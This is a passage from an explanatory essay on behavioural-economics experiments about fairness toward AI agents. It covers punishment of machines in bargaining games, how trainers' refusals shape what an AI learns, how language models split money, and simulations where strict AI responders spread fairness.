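Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was an independent agent and others that it was a delegate acting for a human. This made little difference to how players treated it. The gap in earnings was 16.0 pence per round for independent agents and 14.8 pence for delegates. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but people clearly didn't treat a delegate as they would treat the person it represented.

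Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, told participants that an algorithm imitated human behaviour, that it maximised its own gains, or nothing about how it worked. Participants generally treated the algorithm the same way in all three cases. This is surprising if people punish bad intentions, since an algorithm built to maximise its own gains seems a better target than one that copies people.

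Naming a human beneficiary increased generosity much more in von Schenk and colleagues' experiments than in Godazgar's. But von Schenk's participants decided whether to share money with a partner who had no say, while Godazgar's competed with the delegate for the same points. People may see little reason to give a rival a larger share because it represents someone.

### The price and frequency of fines

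In the public goods game of Makovi and colleagues, participants in some groups could fine any of the other three players after each round. A fine cost the payer 4 units (2 cents) and took 12 units (6 cents) from the target. The target therefore lost three units for each unit the payer spent, the same ratio as when someone rejects an offer of $2.50 out of $10.

All fines were the same size, so participants could punish machines more heavily only by fining them more often. The table shows the rates and the cost per player calculated from them.

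| What players could do | Fines on supposed humans | Fines on supposed machines | Average spent on fines over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | About 2% of opportunities | About 4% | 2.5 cents on humans, about 5 cents on machines |
| Fine or reward | About 3% | About 4% | About 4 cents on humans, about 5 cents on machines |

People fined supposed machines at least as often as supposed humans, but rarely fined either. In the groups that could only fine, players had 60 opportunities each and fined supposed humans about once and supposed machines two or three times. The researchers couldn't test the difference properly because fines were too rare for their statistical model to produce an estimate.

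Some of the difference probably reflects how much the players contributed. All the supposed machines were people, and in the groups that could only fine, players who thought their partners were machines contributed between 1.0 and 4.2 fewer tokens out of 20, so there was more free riding to punish. When players could also give rewards, the two kinds of group contributed about equally, and their fine rates were closer too. A fairer test would compare how often players fined a human and a supposed machine that had contributed the same amount.

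The 4 percent rate of fines on supposed machines suggests that most players didn't think a fine was worth the money. Makovi and colleagues point out that punishing people can cause resentment and retaliation, which should be less of a worry with machines. If that worry were the main reason people hold back, fines on supposed machines should have been common.

Envy doesn't explain the fines well either. With several players, the Fehr-Schmidt formula averages the gaps between a player and each of the others. A player who fines someone ahead of her closes that gap by at most 8 units, because the target loses 12 and she loses 4. But if the other two players are level with her or ahead, she also falls 4 units further behind each of them, which adds 8 back. She has paid 4 units and is at least as far behind overall, so the formula predicts that she won't fine anyone on her own, however much she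 dislikes being behind. Those who did must have been angry or hoped to change what the target did next.

### Fines that correct, express anger or reach an owner

A player who fines a free rider can recover the money if the free rider then contributes more. Each extra token the target contributes earns every player 0.4 units, so a fine of 4 units breaks even once the target has contributed 10 more tokens than it otherwise would have, for example one extra token per round for ten rounds. Because groups stayed together for 20 rounds, even a selfish player could have a reason to fine a free rider early on.

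The instructions described machines as "computer programs that make decisions", which gave participants little basis for judging whether a machine would respond to a fine. The supposed machines did respond, because they were people, and contributions rose when fines were possible. A player who fined one might well have concluded that the program was learning.

To separate fines meant to correct behaviour from fines given in anger, researchers usually look at the last round, when a fine can no longer improve anyone's later behaviour. Makovi and colleagues told participants that the game could last up to 40 rounds but stopped it after 20, so that people wouldn't change their behaviour as the end approached. This was sensible for studying cooperation, but it meant that participants didn't know which round was the last. It is also unclear whom participants thought they were hurting, since the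 machines had no named owner.

Changing what the machine can learn and who receives its money would lead people with different motives to choose differently. For each of the three motives, the table shows the predicted choices of someone who has only that motive.

| Machine that players can fine | To correct it | To express anger | To hit the person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from fines; nobody gets its money | Fine | Fine | No fine |
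| Cannot learn; nobody gets its money | No fine | Fine | No fine |
| Cannot learn; its money goes to the person who set its rule | Fine only if that person might change the rule | Fine | Fine |
| Cannot learn; its money goes to an uninvolved stranger | No fine | Fine, unless sparing the stranger matters more | No fine |

A third-party punishment game would be a cleaner test, because the onlooker who pays to fine the machine gains nothing if it improves. If she paid to fine a machine that could not learn and whose earnings went to nobody, she could only be expressing disapproval.

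People reject unfair splits even when this won't change anyone's behavior, which suggests that some would pay to impose a fine that only expressed disapproval. Fines would probably fall if a stranger bore the cost, since Fu and colleagues found people more lenient when an AI's earnings might go to an uninvolved participant.

It is less certain how people would treat an owner who is responsible for the machine. Erlei's responders demanded more from an AI that represented a human proposer, even though doing so risked that person's earnings as well as their own. They may have blamed the proposer for the AI's involvement, despite the proposer's passive role, or they may have been thinking only about the AI.

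Avoiding a commercial agent could also affect its owner. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, a bot that haggles over prices with customers of the fashion retailer ASOS. A shopper who pays full price elsewhere to avoid haggling with a bot may not care how it treats anyone else. If enough shoppers did this, the retailer would have a reason to change or remove the bot. But the retailer would learn only that customers dislike the bot, and could respond by making it seem more human without making its offers more generous.

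## What the findings mean for specifying fairness in AI training

What an AI learns from people's refusals depends on the objective its developer sets. Participants in the 2023 experiments had to guess that objective. A developer who trains a real system on people's choices has to specify it, and depending on the objective, the same refusals can produce a stingy AI or a fair one.

### The same refusals under different objectives

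The acceptance rates in this example are invented. Ordinary responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 0.8, $4 with probability 0.9 and $5 every time. People who know their choices will train an AI accept $3 with probability only 0.6 and accept the other offers at the same rates as ordinary responders.

An AI proposer that maximises its own expected payoff multiplies what it would keep by the chance of acceptance.

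| Offer | AI keeps | Expected payoff, ordinary responders | Expected payoff, informed responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | 7 × 0.8 = $5.60 | 7 × 0.6 = $4.20 |
| $4 | $6 | 6 × 0.9 = $5.40 | 6 × 0.9 = $5.40 |
| $5 | $5 | 5 × 1 = $5.00 | 5 × 1 = $5.00 |

Trained on ordinary responders, the AI offers $3. Trained on informed ones, it offers $4. If the developer pools the two groups and a share f of the responders are informed, an offer of $3 earns

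7 × (0.8 − 0.2f) = 5.6 − 1.4f

This falls below $5.40 once f passes 0.2/1.4, or about 14 percent, so about one informed person in seven is enough to raise everyone's offer. The share is this small because offers of $3 and $4 had nearly the same expected payoff to begin with. If ordinary responders accepted $3 with probability 0.85, f would have to pass about 31 percent before the offer rose to $4.

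Simulations have produced the same kind of result. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) used a language model's answers to train an artificial responder, which learned to reject offers below 20 percent. A proposer trained against it learned to keep $8 and offer $2. Its objective only required it to find the lowest offer the responder would accept.

Acceptances also influence an AI proposer's later offers. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT models playing a repeated game over $100 raised their offers by about $4 to $8 on average after a refusal and lowered them by about $1 to $4 after an acceptance. People who accept low offers from such a proposer lead it to offer less next time, even if they don't intend to.

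If an AI learns to answer offers by copying responders, its behavior changes gradually as more of its trainers are informed. It would accept a $3 offer 80 percent of the time after ordinary training, about 77 percent with one informed person in seven, and 60 percent after informed training. But if the developer has it always give the most common answer, it accepts $3 in every case, and the money trainers gave up by rejecting offers has no effect on its answers.

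A developer could also tell the AI to reduce inequality. That can't be the only goal, because a refused offer leaves both players with nothing, which is perfectly equal. One solution is to subtract β times the gap between the players' payoffs from the AI's own payoff, using Fehr and Schmidt's β. At the published average of 0.331, an offer of $3 to ordinary responders is worth 0.8 × (7 − 0.331 × 4), or about 4.5, to the AI. An offer of $4 is worth about 4.8, and an offer of $5 is worth 5. The AI therefore splits evenly, as it would for any β above about 0.22. It also splits evenly if only informed people supply the data, so with this goal the trainers' extra refusals don't change its offer.

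### Working backwards from a refusal

Another method tries to infer what people value from what they do. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) trained an AI on the behavior of people playing an online cooking game, in which they could leave onions on a bridge for another player instead of concentrating on their own score. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for goals that would explain the players' choices and then gives the AI those goals. The AI can then act on them in situations where it has no example to copy.

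A trainer who refuses $3 may do so partly to teach the AI, which makes it hard to infer her preferences from the refusal. A system that doesn't model this motive would overestimate how much she dislikes getting less than the other player. It could then wrongly predict that she'd refuse $3 from another person when no AI was learning. To separate the two motives, the system needs data showing which choices she made with the training in mind, and preferably some that she made without it.

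### The case that training distorts the data

Treiman and colleagues (2024) write that AI models often learn from human behaviour on the assumption that it is unbiased. Their experiments show that this assumption fails when people know their behaviour will be used for training.

The best argument for including ordinary people's responses in training is that many systems need to predict what people will do, regardless of what they should do. In the invented example, a bargaining agent trained only on informed responders predicts 40 refusals for every hundred offers of $3, but ordinary people refuse only 20.

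People who can train an AI to be fair can also train it towards other goals. Treiman told WashU that other people might have different agendas, and the 2023 paper by Treiman and colleagues raises the concern that doctors could train an AI to agree with their own diagnoses. It also cites work on strategic manipulation, a branch of machine learning theory about people who accept some cost to change the data an algorithm learns from. In some of these models, the cost differs between groups. If refusing $3 really cost $3, the people who could most easily spare it would have the most influence over what the AI learned.

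The distortion might also spread. Former trainers kept refusing low offers days later, and an AI might pass their stricter standard on to people who had never trained one. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 percent of trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3 percent where it matched. Interacting with the AI made their judgements more biased. Bias is easy to define in that experiment because each set of faces has a correct answer, but it's much less clear what the correct rate of refusing $3 would be.

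### The case that people are saying what they want

Calling the trainers' choices distorted implies that an undistorted version exists. Ordinary refusals are a poor candidate because they change when responders have to name a minimum offer in advance, or when the players have earned or bought their roles. Zhang and colleagues found that people can even pick up an aversion to inequality by learning what somebody else prefers. A responder who has heard nothing about AI is in one particular situation among many, and it's hard to see why choices made in that situation should be the standard for fairness.

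The better argument is that people answer a different question once they know their choices will train an AI. A responder offered $3 in an ordinary game decides whether she wants $3. If an AI is learning from her, she is also deciding what it should offer, perhaps to a great many people. Similarly, a driving instructor might stop fully at every junction while a pupil is watching, then roll through the same junctions on her way home. The lesson is better evidence of how she thinks people should drive, and she isn't misleading the pupil about that. People who choose an AI's principle from behind a veil of ignorance also choose differently from people who know their position, but their choices aren't usually called distorted.

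The trainers in the example also achieve something worthwhile. Suppose the AI learns from them to offer $4 and then deals with ordinary responders. The expected payoff to the AI's side falls by 20 cents a round, from $5.60 to $5.40, while the responder's rises by $1.20, from 0.8 × $3 = $2.40 to 0.9 × $4 = $3.60.

Still, the experiments don't fully support calling the refusals a "considered preference". Treiman and colleagues see the refusals in their 2025 experiments as a way people embed their biases in AI, and the refusals alone don't show that people thought carefully. Most people in the 2026 study didn't read how an AI would use their choices. Even a thoughtful trainer in the 2023 study couldn't have worked out the effect of refusing $4 without knowing how the AI would learn.

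The trainers' choices are therefore probably better evidence than ordinary refusals about which direction people want an AI to move, but poor evidence about how far. They are worse than ordinary refusals for predicting what people will accept, because a trainer may refuse $4 either because she finds it unfair or because she finds it fair enough but hopes that refusing will get the AI to offer $5.

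### What a developer would write down

A developer who sees the shift as a distortion wants the ordinary acceptance rate. She would record whether each person knew about the training and whether they had trained an AI before, since the effect can outlast the session. Where the law allows, she could collect the choices first and ask permission to use them afterwards. If she only has choices from people who knew about the training, she can estimate the shift from a randomised comparison and correct for it, which in the example means adjusting the acceptance rate from 60 percent back to 80.

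If she regards the choices as considered preferences, she needs a record of whether people knew how the AI would learn, who would interact with it and who would keep its money. She should also ask them which split the AI ought to propose, because "Offer $5" is a much clearer instruction than a refusal of $4. She can guard against insincere answers by requiring people to give something up for the split they choose.

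Developers can use ordinary choices to forecast whether an offer will succeed and stated splits to help decide whether it is the right offer to make. If people say that the AI should offer $5, doing so costs its owner 60 cents a round compared with offering $3, based on ordinary acceptance rates. Somebody then has to decide whether the owner should bear that cost, because data on refusals can't settle it. The worst option is to pool all the records without labels. The AI then offers $3 when 13 percent of people are informed and $4 when 15 percent are, although nobody chose either outcome.

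### How language models divide $10

AI agents that bargain today probably run on language models, which already tend to divide money in certain ways before anyone trains them on refusals. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models as proposers and responders with sums from $10 to $10,000, usually repeating each set-up 50 times. The table gives averages over all set-ups.

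| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the purely selfish player of economic theory. The last two models in the table gave away more than they kept, which human proposers rarely do.

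A single model's offers can vary widely with the prompt, which the averages don't show. The larger Llama model offered about 92 percent when the prompt told it that it had $10 to divide with another AI, but only about 20 percent when a user asked it how much to offer. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Describing the responder as a person raised the offers of four models but lowered Gemma's by about 24 percentage points.

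Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the very generous offers come from training on human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards helpful and polite answers. That is plausible, but they didn't compare any model before and after this training. In the models' explanations, fairness was mostly a way to avoid having an offer refused, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that these explanations aren't reliable evidence of how a model arrived at its offer.

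They also conclude that the models give up much of what they could earn. The size of that loss depends on the assumption that people accept offers of 25 percent or more and refuse anything less. Under that assumption, a proposer could safely keep 75 percent, so an even split loses a third of the possible payoff. With the more gradual acceptance rates of the invented example, an even split earns $5 instead of $5.60, a loss of 11 percent.

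Polachek and colleagues tested ten models with the instructions that Andersen and colleagues had used in Indian villages. Average ultimatum offers ran from 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45 percent for GPT-5.1, compared with 19 percent for the villagers. Only five of the models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five gave more in the dictator game, where the other player couldn't refuse, so their ultimatum offers can't have been a response to the threat of refusal.

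The instructions explain to the proposer that she would leave with the most money by making the lowest possible offer. This probably accounts for some of the very low offers, and it may be why the villagers offered far less than the usual 40 percent. The 45 percent from GPT-5.1 is more striking because the prompt gave it a reason to offer less. Small changes in wording also affected offers. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less when the prompt gave them some initial wealth, and most offered more when an extra sentence told them to respond like a human.

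Language models may be less likely than people to refuse an unfair offer when refusing means losing their own share. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* found that GPT-3.5, a much older model, advised refusing unfair offers at most 10 percent of the time, while people in a comparable game refused 40 percent. Someone who lets such a model answer for her could accept splits she would have turned down herself.

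The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and may divide money differently. A developer who wants fair offers would still need to test a model with the role, sums and wording it will have in use.

### Training a preference directly

Researchers can try to give a model a stated preference instead of relying on it to learn fairness from refusals. *General Social Agents* (2025) began with six two-option dictator games taken from the economists Charness and Rabin. People were split between the options in all but one game, but an unadjusted language model chose the same option almost every time. The researchers then created agents with different degrees of concern for efficiency, self-interest and equality, and fitted the mix of agents to the human choices.

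Six games are easy to fit, so a good match wouldn't prove much. For comparison, the researchers also fitted agents whose traits were liking a television comedy, taxidermy and swimming. Even a perfect match would be of limited use for specifying fairness, because it would reproduce the selfish people along with the fair ones. That helps with simulating a population but not with choosing how one agent should behave.

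*Social Priors* (2026) used a more direct method, giving models either prosocial or antisocial training and then testing them in games. In a trust game, the models with prosocial training generally sent their partners more. OLMo, one of the models, sent a stranger $2.30 before either kind of training, $3.40 after prosocial training, and $1.10 after antisocial training.

OLMo predicted a lower return after prosocial training ($12.60) than after antisocial training ($13.20), so its larger transfers after prosocial training didn't come from expecting more back. A developer who checks only how much a model gives could therefore miss that its predictions about other people haven't changed to match. The difference between the two kinds of training was also smaller when the partner was an AI agent, so generosity trained in one setting may not fully carry over to another.

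### Machines that refuse and machines that give

In experiments by Treiman and colleagues (2025), people trained an AI to respond to offers, and many taught it to refuse unfair ones. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such an AI could be useful. In its mathematical model, AI that rejects unfair offers spreads fairness better than AI that makes generous ones.

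The model has 100 simulated people who always propose and 100 who always respond, plus some AI agents in either role. Everyone deals with everyone on the other side. A proposer offers either half of the sum or a tenth, and a responder demands either half or a tenth. The AI agents follow fixed rules: AI proposers always offer half, and AI responders always demand it. The simulated people sometimes switch at random, but mostly they copy others in their own role, including the AI agents. The probability that one player copies another is

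1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

where d is how much more the other player earns and s is the strength of selection. When s is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 0.4 more only 51 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. When s is 100, she practically always does.

Strict AI responders promote fairness by making low offers less profitable, since a proposer who makes them a low offer earns nothing. Once human proposers offer half, human responders earn the same whichever minimum they set, and copying the AI agents leads them to choose the strict one. Generous AI proposers pay every responder half, so they give nobody a reason to become stricter. A single strict AI responder was enough to make both human groups fair under weak selection, but it took about 58 under the strongest selection, where generous AI proposers alone had no effect.

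The figure of 58 looks too low. If every human responder accepts a tenth, a proposer who offers a tenth earns 0.9 × 100 / (100 + M), where M is the number of strict AI responders. With 58 of them, she earns 0.57, compared with 0.5 for offering half. Offering half earns more only when M exceeds 80. Players who almost always copy higher earners should rarely switch to the lower-earning offer by chance, so the number needs checking. The advantage of strict responders over generous proposers, however, clearly follows from the payoffs.

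Song and colleagues also tried an AI proposer that offers half to people who demand it and a tenth to everyone else. Under the strongest selection, about eight of these agents were enough to promote fairness, because they make it profitable to be strict. This assumes that the AI knows exactly the minimum each person will accept. With these agents, full fairness emerged almost always in about half of the parameter combinations tested, compared with about 88 percent for agents with fixed rules. Until people become stricter, this AI also exploits anyone who would settle for less than half by offering them only a tenth.

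An earlier model, in Cimpeanu and Stewart's *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023), shows how such a plan can go wrong. Everyone both made and received offers, and AI agents tried to offer each person the least she would accept. Some populations became fair and some stayed selfish. In others, people dealt fairly with the AI agents but selfishly with one another, and refused every human offer. This last outcome disappeared when the minimum offers the AI agents would accept were centred on half instead of a quarter, so a mildly demanding AI could do more harm than a strict one.

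The people in these models care about earnings and don't dislike inequality, so none of them gives up money for fairness on principle. The AI responders bear the cost of refusing offers, whereas in the experiments human trainers bear it. Song's model also assumes that people treat and copy machines as they would other people, and its result would be weaker if they copied machines less readily. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, participants said they cared somewhat less about equality when an AI decided for the other person (2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.26). Fairness also doesn't make the simulated people richer as a group, since an accepted offer always divides the same sum. It moves money from proposers to responders, and every refusal destroys some.

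### From splitting $10 to other kinds of fairness

An even split is an obvious standard when two strangers divide a windfall, and money is easy to divide. Treiman and colleagues limit their conclusions to situations that resemble this game, which they contrast with allocating donated kidneys. A kidney can't be split, and people disagree about how much weight to give a patient's time on the waiting list, age and urgency. Someone's refusal of $3 doesn't show how they would weigh these factors.

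Fairness can also mean that a system works equally well for different people. Speaking to WashU, Ho mentioned facial recognition software that is less accurate for people of colour, partly because of unrepresentative training data. Better data might fix that, but trainers can't fix it by refusing low offers, because facial recognition doesn't involve offers.

In other cases, two reasonable standards conflict. Algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend are a well-known example. In a hypothetical case, 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, as will 20 of the 100 in group B. An algorithm flags 50 people in A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in B, of whom 16 reoffend. In both groups, 80 percent of its flags are correct and it catches 80 percent of reoffenders. But among people who would not have reoffended, it wrongly flags 20 percent in A (10 of 50) and only 5 percent in B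 (4 of 80).

The developer must give up equality on at least one of the other measures to equalise the wrongful flags, unless the predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. People might well pay to influence that choice too. But they would first need to know which measures conflict and who would bear the errors, and an experimenter would have to offer them something more informative than an accept-or-reject button.
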